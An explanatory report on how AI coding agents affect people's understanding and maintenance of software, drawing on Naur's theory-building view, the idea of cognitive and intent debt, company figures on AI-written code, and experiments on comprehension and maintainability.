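# Keeping software understandable to people when AI agents write and maintain it

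## What understanding a software system means and what coding agents change

A computer program is a text that programmers write in a formal language and a machine carries out. In a large system, the text runs to hundreds of thousands of lines or more, spread over many files. A team keeps those files in a repository, which also holds the accompanying documents and the full history of changes. Someone who wants to change the program usually prepares the changes separately and submits them as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can check before anyone merges it into the shared code. Most teams also keep tests, small programs that run parts of the main one and check the results for mistakes somebody thought of in advance. If a shop's software has to add 20% tax, a test might enter a price of 100 and fail unless the result is 120.

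Programmers have to keep changing a program after it first runs. They correct faults, add features that customers ask for, and adapt the code to outside changes such as new tax rates. This work is called maintenance, and maintainability is how easily programmers can do it on a given codebase.

A coding agent is an AI system that does much of this work itself. A person describes a task, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, tries again where they fail and submits the result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own shift to agents in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). From 2023 to 2025, its staff copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. Agents then began to edit whole files, and they now run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

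A system can work, pass its tests and keep changing even though none of the people responsible for it have read most of its code. How much that matters depends on what people need to understand about the system.

### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while making the program, and that the code and its documents are secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called this knowledge a theory. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity when they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have the theory of Newton's mechanics, for example, a person must see how the law that force equals mass times acceleration applies to pendulums and planets, and recognize new cases where it applies, rather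 than just recite it.

Program theory is knowledge of what a program does, why it is built that way and how it can safely change. A programmer who has it can say what each part of the code deals with in the outside world, and why the code takes its current form when others would give the same output. When someone asks for a new feature, they can see which existing part of the program the request resembles, and so where the feature belongs. Naur thought no set of written rules could replace this last ability. People recognize faces and tunes without being able to list the criteria they use, and he held that programmers recognize similar requests in much the same way.

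His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. A team he calls group A had written a good one. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to build on A's work. B had the full program text with annotations, lengthy written discussions of the design, and a contract that entitled it to personal advice from A.

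Group B drew up plans for the extensions and sent them to Group A for review. In several major cases, the plans ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. B proposed adding patches instead, which would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. A's members saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. After B had its compiler, other programmers in B's organization took it over without guidance from A. About ten years later, a member of A found that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

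Naur's second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could think of no other document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but regularly got stuck on problems that the installers solved easily.

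Naur took these anecdotes from his own experience or from people close to the events, and he gives no measurements. The compiler case is still some evidence, because B was motivated and had thorough documents that covered the very facilities it overlooked. We can't tell from it how often this happens, or whether B would have done better with six more months of reading.

Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People notice it is dead only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can give an intelligent answer. To revive the program, a new team has to rebuild the theory, which Naur called "strictly impossible" to do from the documents alone. He thought someone new to a program was like someone learning a musical instrument, because both have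 to practise under the guidance of a person who already has the skill.

A few lines later, Naur softens the claim. He calls reviving a program's theory "at best costly" and says it may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the code. This weaker claim is much easier to believe, since people do sometimes work out what an abandoned program does. He advises discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expects to cost no more, though he gives no figures.

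### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor to software in 1992. A team that ships immature code saves time now but works more slowly later, and that slower work is the interest on the debt. Technical debt in this sense consists of choices in the code itself that make later changes harder. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds two other kinds, cognitive debt and intent debt.

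Cognitive debt is the gap between what a team understands about its system and what it needs to understand to do its work. Storey treats it as a property of the whole team that builds up over time. No single member has to understand everything, and in large systems nobody ever has. The members only need to know enough between them to change the system safely.

Intent debt consists of goals, constraints and reasons that are missing from a system's documents and other records, or are out of date there. For example, perhaps only two people know the limit on how long a page may take to load, and one of them leaves. Requirements, tests that express a purpose, and decision records (short dated notes of a choice and the reasons for it) reduce this debt.

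Storey, who teaches at the University of Victoria in Canada, arrived at the model partly through an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week eight one team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code, hurried work and architectural shortcuts. When Storey went through it with them, no one could explain how the parts were supposed to fit together or why the team had made certain design decisions, and no one had recorded the reasons.

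In Storey's account each debt feeds the others:

- Where nobody has recorded the purpose of a system, new and returning members cannot form an accurate picture of it, so intent debt becomes cognitive debt.
- People who do not understand a system cannot write down what it is for, which turns cognitive debt back into intent debt.
- They also make poor decisions when they change the code, and this adds technical debt.
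- Messy code is harder to reason about, so technical debt deepens cognitive debt.

Intent debt is a problem for agents as well as people. An agent without access to the reasons behind a system may make a change that is technically correct but does not serve the system's purpose.

The model is a way of sorting problems, not a measured result. The student team is a single case with no comparison team working without AI, and Storey does not measure how much of its code AI had written. The code may well have been messy too. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. If the students had spent a month tidying their code, it would have been cleaner, but they still would have had no account of why it was built that way.

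Michael Würsch and others object that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and good documentation already prevent this kind of loss, so cognitive debt is just poor discipline under a new name. In a follow-up post, Storey agrees in principle but answers that incentives have changed, and that when code is so easy to produce, even a disciplined team has to hold itself back for its understanding to keep up. Others doubt that the understanding is needed at all, since managers have always had to trust their teams. But a manager can ask the person who did the work, so the comparison fails if no person did it.

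*PAUSE* (2026) credits the term "cognitive debt" to a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest neural connectivity in those using ChatGPT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on that study, argue for a more conservative reading of its results. The MIT study concerned individuals writing essays, whereas Storey applies the term to teams and software, a distinction *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) also makes. The term had reached programming by October 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an essay by Simon Højberg on the cognitive debt of coding with language models. It was already "gaining traction" when Storey first blogged about it in February 2026.

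Jason Gorman apparently coined "comprehension debt" in 2025, though the source for this, thenote.app's *Comprehension debt*, is weak. Addy Osmani (2026) popularized the term in *Comprehension Debt* and treats it as the same thing as cognitive debt. However, he defines it more broadly, as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human being genuinely understands. By that definition, the debt grows with every unread line, including lines that nobody will ever need to read. The narrower sense is more useful to a team deciding where to focus its attention, because it measures the gap against what the work requires.

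### What changes when an agent writes the code

Until recently, programmers could hardly write code without understanding some of it. Even a hurried, ugly solution required them to work out what the code had to do and in what order, and so, as Storey puts it, to form at least a partial mental model. A person can merge an agent's code without doing this, by describing what they want, checking that the tests pass and accepting the change. Some people do study the code closely, but understanding it now takes a deliberate effort, usually with the next task waiting. It takes experiments to measure how much understanding people lose in practice.

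Programmers worked with code they only partly understood long before AI. They inherited systems whose authors had left, built on libraries they did not fully understand, and pasted in answers from the website Stack Overflow without working out why they ran. Storey acknowledges this and says what is new is how fast the gap in understanding can grow and how hard it is to notice. Copying was limited by the need to find a suitable snippet and fit it into the surrounding code, which took a little thought, but an agent can now do that work.

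The gap is hard to notice. Osmani observes that technical debt shows up in slow builds and tangled modules, whereas code that nobody understands can look clean and pass every test. Willison (2026) used prompts to generate whole features in some of his own projects without reviewing them. This worked surprisingly well until he no longer had a firm picture of what the projects could do. Each further feature became harder to reason about, and eventually he could not decide with confidence where to take the projects next. His account is the experience of one experienced programmer who deliberately skipped review. A team that reads every change should fare better, if it can keep up.

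In Naur's terms, a program is dead when nobody holds its theory, so a program that agents wrote and nobody studied is dead from its first day, even if it runs. Naur expected this to become apparent when someone next asked for a change. But an agent can often make that change too, so the lack of understanding may stay hidden until the agent fails or somebody has to answer for what the system did. Naur's remedy was to rewrite the program from scratch, which was supposed to give the new team a theory because they would do the writing. If an agent does the rewriting, the team may understand the new program no better than the old one.

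### How much code AI now writes

Companies that publish figures on AI-written code count different things. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records have gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Earlier figures also depended on what was counted. When Anthropic's chief executive spoke of 90% on many teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged lines nearer 50%.

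The total amount of code has also grown. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Together, the two figures roughly imply that for every line an engineer merged in 2024, Claude now writes more than six, which somebody would have to read to know the system equally well. Anthropic warns that lines are a crude measure, but there is clearly much more to read. One employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

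Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reports that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024. Google does not explain whether it counts lines or changes, or how it treats code that a person and an AI wrote together. An engineer's approval shows that they accepted the code, but it is not evidence that they could explain it.

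OpenAI reports that its coding agent Codex accounts for 99.8% of the weekly output tokens (the small chunks of text that language models produce) generated inside the company. That is a share of what AI produces there, including work for the legal and finance departments, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's code people still write. The only figure for code is an estimate by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said at a conference in 2026 that AI was writing 80% of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) relays the estimate from Business Insider, with no method attached.

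Evidence from outside these companies is less complete. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put the AI-written share of code at about 30% for Microsoft, a figure its chief executive had given in April 2025, and reported a similar share for Salesforce. It also cited a study in the journal *Science* of code on GitHub, a platform that hosts much of the world's software. The study found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions (small units of code) in the US and a lower share elsewhere. All three figures are now too old to rely on. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the code-checking company Sonar, respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry. The most recent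 broad count comes from GitHub itself. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), 110 million pull requests (proposed code changes) on the platform began with an agent's draft in September 2026. These made up over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, and include proposals that people later rewrote or rejected.

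## How well people understand the code agents write for them

Researchers measure how well people understand AI-written code by having them produce code with and without AI, then taking the AI away and testing them. Some researchers ask questions about the code, some have people extend it, and some plant errors in it and time how long people take to find them.

In most of the results, people know code less well when AI wrote it for them. But the size of the loss varies a lot, and so does the evidence that it makes later work harder.

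### Students tested on a game an agent had built

Several of these experiments gave people a chatbot and had them copy its code across themselves. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edited the files directly. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a version of tic-tac-toe on a 5-by-5 board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students used the agent. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code, helped only with syntax, and gave generic snippets of at most five lines. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot group wrote most of their code themselves, so the study compares delegating code to an agent with writing it with syntax help.

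The students worked for up to 50 minutes, then took a surprise test of 12 questions about their own code. They could not look at the code during the test, apart from short extracts in some questions. A language model wrote the questions from each student's files, and the researchers checked samples for mistakes.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they knew their code much less well. The overall gap was more than 0.80 in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the typical spread within them. By convention, 0.8 is large. The gap depended heavily on the type of question:

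| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in the code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognize their own code beside an equivalent version | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Identify what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what a change to the code would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The biggest gap is in recognizing one's own code, where the agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two versions. However, a maintainer rarely needs to remember which of two equivalent versions is in the file. The gap in understanding the code's purpose is more worrying, because someone who doesn't know what a piece of code is for can't judge whether it still does its job.

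Both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, even though this question comes closest to Naur's idea of knowing how a program can safely change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation looks weak, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. However, each student had only three such questions, with the relevant code in front of them, whereas in a real system they would have to find that code first.

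Part of the overall gap may also come from the length of the code. The JavaScript that ran the game was about 125 lines long for the agent users and 83 for the chatbot users, so the agent users had about 50% more to remember.

Students who put less effort into working with the agent tended to score lower. The six who at some point let edits through automatically, by typing the next request without reviewing the last result, averaged 61.5%. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7%, still below the chatbot group. Students who pasted the task's requirements into their requests averaged 65%, while those who translated them into technical terms averaged 74%.

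The careful reviewers had also done better on a web programming quiz that everyone took beforehand. Careful review was still linked to understanding after the researchers adjusted for this, but each group had only six or seven students, so one or two could change its average a lot. People who already understood the code may also have been more willing to read it. The result is therefore only weak support for comprehension gates, which require a person to show that they understand a change before anyone may merge it.

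All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colored symbols and a reset button to their game, with only the snippet chatbot to help. The agent users did about 4 percentage points better, although they should have done worse if poor understanding makes later changes harder. The difference could easily be chance (p = .71).

Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, starting from a more complete game gained the agent users about 18 points, and knowing the code less well lost them about 20. When they controlled for how good the first version was, the result reversed and the agent users did worse.

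I would not lean heavily on that reversal.

Nearly everyone built a good first version with the agent, but with the chatbot, stronger programmers built better ones. So if a chatbot user and an agent user built equally good games, the chatbot user was probably the better programmer. The researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure programming skill. Overall, using the agent did not leave students worse at the next change, at least on a game this small.

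### Finding errors in self-written, generated and unseen code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig tested how well people notice that something is wrong, a skill closer to everyday maintenance. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant received three short Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task alone, solved another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, and only read the description of the third.

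The experimenter then planted errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Each program the participant had produced contained four, and a ready-made solution to the task they had only read about contained five. Participants searched all three programs for the errors without tools.

| Code | Errors found | Seconds per error | Share of marks that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 | 2.4% |
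| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 | 12.7% |

People took about 2.7 times as long per error in code they had never seen as in code they had written themselves. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the tables clearly show it. The times are averages from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participants' experience.

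Participants' results with chatbot-generated code were much closer to their results with code they had written themselves than to those with code they had never seen. They evidently learned a good deal about the generated code by prompting the chatbot, judging its answers and fitting them into the program. They still needed about 22% less time per error in self-written code than in generated code, though the plausible range is 1% to 38%.

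Some of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in self-written programs, compared with 34% in generated ones. Remembering the code helps on the same afternoon, but probably much less a year later. Five participants also said that making mistakes while writing had taught them where the code was likely to go wrong, which might help for longer.

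As with the students and their game, the results depended on how people used the tool. Those who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and kept more lines of the chatbot's code, took longer to find errors. Participants did not obviously use the time they saved for extra checking. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

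The averages allow a rough calculation of how large that future problem is:

- Writing took 24 minutes 41 seconds alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot, a saving of 610 seconds.
- The later search took 2 minutes 3 seconds in self-written code and 2 minutes 33 seconds in generated code, a cost of 30 seconds.
- Dividing 610 by 30 gives about 20.

A programmer would have to search the code for errors about 20 times before the extra searching used up the time saved. On time alone, the chatbot is therefore well worth using for a single small method (a named unit of code that does one job). But participants also missed more errors in generated code. With four errors per program, they missed about a third of an error more, which adds up to roughly seven more missed errors over 20 searches. If one of those errors miscalculated customers' invoices, the harm could far outweigh the ten minutes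 saved.

The figure of 20 also doesn't apply to a real system. Each task involved writing only one method, so nobody had to work out which of several hundred files contained the fault, or what else a repair would break. Program theory matters most for that work, and lacking it might add hours instead of seconds. But an agent can save much more than ten minutes on a large task, and it can also help find the fault. A team that wanted its own break-even point would have to measure the time saved and the time lost on its own code.

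### Experiments that found a small loss or none

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues studied a larger and more varied group of 69 people, including 14 professional developers. Each person did one task with any AI tools they liked and one without AI, and had up to 75 minutes for each. The professionals wrote a program for managing gift lists and added features to an existing Snake game. Participants then wrote answers to technical questions that a language model had generated about the code they had just produced.

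The median score was 100% without AI and 87.5%, or seven questions in eight, with AI. The median participant also got more than twice as far through the task with AI, so participants using it probably had more code to answer questions about. The loss of understanding may be larger than this seemingly small drop in scores. Since the typical person without AI got everything right, the questions were too easy to separate adequate understanding from excellent understanding.

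In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Yunhan Qiao and colleagues report that students adding features to a system other people had written worked faster and passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Their understanding of the system did not detectably improve. The sample was small, with *Code Comprehension With Github Copilot*, by Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, describing 15 graduate students who worked both with and without the tool. The result shows that passing more tests is weak evidence of better understanding, though it doesn't show that Copilot reduced understanding. Students with higher comprehension more often went back to inspect and revise the code, but they may have done so because they already understood it.

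In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, including Storey, used the most realistic system of these studies, an online shop with 234 front-end files and 13 server files. The 21 students first added user registration, some using ChatGPT and others only ordinary web search. They all then added a login feature without outside help. After each task, they sketched the system's structure and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

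Later papers can make this sound like a simple null result. Oertel and colleagues summarize it as no major difference in comprehension between the AI and no-AI groups, and then mention differences between types of user. Alakmeh and colleagues themselves put the emphasis on those differences, which they say the overall comparison hid. They describe three types:

- Self-sufficient developers understood, planned and made the changes themselves.
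- Understanding-gated developers worked out the concept and the plan, but relied on AI to carry it out.
- AI-steered developers finished quickly with AI, understood little and struggled without it.

The types plausibly describe how people work, but they are partly circular as evidence because the researchers derived them from the same recordings, performance data and questionnaires they used to compare understanding. The lack of a clear difference between the two main groups is not strong evidence either, because with only about ten people in each, even a large effect (0.8) would go undetected more often than not.

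The results might also differ because of who wrote the code. In the experiments by Balepur and Oertel, the people without an agent or full chatbot knew the code because they had written it. In the online shop experiment and Qiao's study, everyone started with a system somebody else had written, so working by hand gave them less of an advantage in understanding it. If that is right, agents reduce understanding most when a team builds something new, because the team misses the knowledge it would have gained by writing the code. None of these experiments was designed to test this.

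### What working developers report

Two studies from Bangladesh provide evidence from professional software developers. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people, mostly software engineers, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. Respondents could agree if this had happened only once, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens.

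Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals and interviewed 20 of them. When respondents picked the problems they had experienced from a list, 64.2% chose reduced understanding of generated code. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees described difficulty recovering the reasons behind AI-written code, and seven of those blamed missing comments or documentation. In Storey's terms, this is intent debt as well as cognitive debt. One developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and still had not opened every file after two weeks of review.

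In the same survey, 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it, but verifying code doesn't always mean reading all of it. Only 25% of the people Latif and colleagues surveyed said they thoroughly read every line before running it, while 73.3% checked code by running it and looking at the output. Someone can check output carefully without knowing how the program works. One of Jahan's interviewees had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could confirm its behavior but not its underlying code.

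Answers like these depend on memory and on how the researchers word the question, and listing "reduced understanding" as an option encourages people to tick it. The answers probably still have some value, because in the experiments by Balepur and Oertel, people who rated their own understanding higher tended to do better on the tests. The surveys also contain evidence in AI's favor. In Jahan's survey, 78.1% of respondents used AI to explain code, and 25 described cases where it had helped them understand a system.

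Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. Partway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. One developer who had deliberately read the name of every function the agent generated could also navigate the code.

Two others had typed almost none of the code but were just as fast. Their teams used a shared set of instructions that made the agent follow a familiar structure, so the two knew where everything would be. This suggests that a team can keep some understanding without writing every line. But knowing where the login code belongs is only part of a program theory, which also includes reasons, such as why the login code locks an account after five attempts.

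The researchers conclude that developers understood code they had written, code they had read deliberately, and code that followed shared conventions, regardless of seniority. Their data only partly support this. Developers at every level, including an intern, managed the task, so seniority wasn't necessary. However, all three people they name as unable to find the right code were juniors. In their survey, about half of those with eight or more years of experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. Experience may therefore help by making developers more likely to read the code.

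Oertel and colleagues found that each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per error, while people who rated their general coding skill higher were faster. A manager therefore can't assume that the most senior person on a project understands the agent's code, and it would be safer to ask who wrote or read it.

### Longer delays, larger systems and whole teams

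Nearly all of these tests took place within hours of the coding. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) also tested people two days later. They gave 55 first-year students three C exercises to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the exercises (89% against 69%) but recalled less about them immediately afterward (41% against 53%). Two days later, the recall scores were 39% and 52%.

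The gap did not close or clearly widen over the two days, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had failed to take the material in rather than forgotten it faster. The questions covered both details of the students' solutions and general programming concepts, which makes the study similar to Shen and Tamkin's experiment on learning with AI, which concerns skills that carry over to other work. Bergh and colleagues also cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

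The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and it is unclear which way that biases the results. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so people have fewer reasons to look closely at its code. But its code may be closer to what they would have written, and so easier to follow. The difference in the amount of code probably matters more. Students in the game experiment sent their agent about six requests and ended up with a program they could have read in a few minutes. Someone who hands an agent several hours of work sees a much smaller part of the result, and I expect them to understand less of it.

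The experiments also test people individually, whereas cognitive debt concerns what a team knows collectively. In Jahan's survey, 54.7% reported less knowledge sharing within their teams. None of these studies followed a team for months, so they can't show whether people catch up as they fix faults and answer questions about the system, or fall further behind with each change.

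## Whether agent-written code is harder to maintain

Losing track of a system does less harm if newcomers can easily understand its code, so researchers study the code itself as well as what its developers remember. Some measure how long another programmer takes to make the next change. Others give the code to another agent or track it through the history of real projects. These methods can give different results, because code that confuses a person may not confuse an agent, and a file may go unchanged for years only because nobody uses it.

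### What static measures count

Several of these studies use static measures, which a tool calculates by reading code without running it. Take this function, which sets the delivery charge for an order:

```python
def delivery_charge(order):
    if order.country == "US":
        if order.total > 50:
            return 0
        return 5
    return 15
```

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. This function has three, ending in charges of 0, 5 and 15. Cognitive complexity aims to reflect how hard the code is to follow, so it adds a penalty for conditions inside other conditions. The outer "if" scores one and the inner "if" scores two, for a total of three. If the function returned 15 for foreign orders first and then checked the order's value, it would give the same results and still have three paths, but its cognitive complexity would drop to two.

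A code smell is a pattern that may work today but makes code harder to understand or change. Suppose the function read its prices from a file and kept running when the file was missing. A tool would flag this because the charges could be wrong without anyone seeing an error.

Duplication is the share of lines that also appear elsewhere in the system. Duplicated code causes trouble when someone changes one copy and misses the other. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured duplication with SonarQube, which usually ignores blocks shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols), so it can miss copies of short functions.

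Static measures are easy to collect across thousands of projects. But they can't show whether 5 is the right charge or why the shop chose it, and a maintainer often needs to know both.

### Programmers extending AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test with people. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application in two phases. In the first, participants added a feature, producing 39 valid solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

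The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the plausible range for AI-assisted code runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave the experiment only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The times are also rough, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and many of them later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. The result is good evidence against a large slowdown, such as AI-assisted code taking twice as long to change. It can't rule out a 20% slowdown, which would matter to a company with ongoing maintenance.

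The participants worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with code completion and chatbots. Nobody handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent, so a person steered the work throughout. The typical AI-assisted solution was also fairly short, with 123 added lines compared with 166 without AI.

One exception added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. It still received the second-highest score of the first phase on CodeHealth, a measure based on code smells and developed by Borg's employer, CodeScene. CodeHealth averages quality across files, so it doesn't reflect how many files somebody has to read.

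Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it. The experiment therefore measures how easily newcomers can work with the code, but does not measure the advantage programmers have when working on code they wrote themselves.

### Agents building on agents' code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, put the same question to agents. Their method, CodeThread, turns a single programming task into two linked ones:

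1. The researchers take a task from an existing benchmark. It consists of a real problem in a public repository, the code as it stood before the fix, and tests that check the fix.
2. They delete the contents of the relevant functions and have an agent write them again from a description.
3. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and does not already solve the problem.
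4. The agent then tries to solve the original problem twice, starting once from the human code and once from its own.

Since both starting points pass the same tests, a difference in the final success rate should come from who wrote the earlier code. The researchers drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. They compared the four models on the tasks where every model had produced a usable first version. Adding up the published results by task type puts that number at 406 and gives these totals:

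| Model | Solved from human code | Solved from its own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 | −25 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −39 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −25 |

Three of the four models did worse on their own code, by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of long tasks that often involve several files. Scores fell most on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The average drop there was 8.2 points, compared with about 6 for new features and about 4 for bug fixes.

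Of the 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 12 favored human code, three favored agent code and one was a tie. The biggest gain for agent code, 6.2 points for Claude, comes from a benchmark with only 16 shared tasks, so it amounts to one extra task solved. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points on the same benchmark amounts to only two tasks.

Each model also attempted each task only once from each starting point, and an agent's results can vary between attempts at the same task. In the 454 cases where the two attempts had different outcomes, the one that started from agent code succeeded 36% of the time. Starting from agent code still looks like a disadvantage overall, but it only weakly predicts the outcome of any particular task.

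Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that might explain the gap. Cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and two measures of length, all measured on the first version, had no detectable effect. The feature most clearly linked to the gap was a difference in how the human and agent versions checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error on missing data, while the agent's version might substitute an empty value and continue. With such a difference, the odds that only the attempt starting from human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

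Changed behavior explains only a small part of these failures. A language model examined 262 cases in which only the human starting point led to success, and it attributed about 21% of the failures to a changed behavior of any kind. It attributed 74% to other causes, which the researchers did not identify.

The comparison may also slightly favor the human code. The projects' developers wrote the follow-up tests while working from their own version, so an agent's version could fail by handling an unusual input differently, even if it was just as easy to change. Such differences still matter to maintainers, because other parts of a system come to depend on these details, which are often undocumented.

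No equally large experiment has had people extend code that an agent wrote on its own. Patel and colleagues left this out of their study because it would have required recruiting many developers. Their results therefore can't fill the gap left by Borg's experiment, since an agent and a person may have trouble with different things.

### Changes to agent-written code in real projects

If agent-written code were much worse, the projects that accept it should have to repair it more often. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 popular repositories over the same period. They found 3,238 later commits (saved sets of changes) across all the files.

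In the first month, agent-created files received about half as many commits as human-created files, and those commits changed a smaller share of each file. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole period, agent-created files received 1,543 commits and human-created files 1,695, a difference of only 9%. The difference in bug fixes was larger, with 181 for agent-created files and 284 for human-created files, although the software that sorted the commits by type is right only about 78% of the time.

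Code may change rarely because it is stable and does its job, or because nobody uses it. If an agent adds an export button that no customer presses, no customer will report that it is broken. Developers may also avoid a file because they can't follow it, and write new code around it instead. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. A team could better separate them in its own system by checking how often the code runs and whether colleagues have built workarounds beside it.

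Developers may also have given agents easier files. If developers keep the payment system for themselves and let an agent write the settings page, the agent's files will need fewer repairs regardless of how well it codes.

The study attributes 83% of the changes to agent-created files to people, but that share is probably too high. The study counts a commit as an agent's only if it carries the name of an agent's account, such as "claude[bot]". Developers who run an agent on their own computer often commit its work under their own names, and the study counts those commits as human. The researchers left out OpenAI's Codex because its commits don't identify it. Some of the "human" files in the comparison group may also contain AI-written code for the same reason.

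*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a much larger sample of 37,623 pull requests that people and five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. It followed merged changes for 90 days to see whether projects reverted (undid) them.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
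| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people, and in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that it makes little sense to treat "AI-generated code" as a single category. That seems right, but the table is a poor basis for choosing a product, because teams decide which agent gets which work, and an agent that mostly receives small, well-defined tasks will have fewer reverts.

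The human pull requests came from 810 repositories that also contained agents' work, but most of the Codex pull requests came from other repositories. The study detected reverts by checking the messages on later commits to the most-changed file, so it could have counted a commit that undid a different change.

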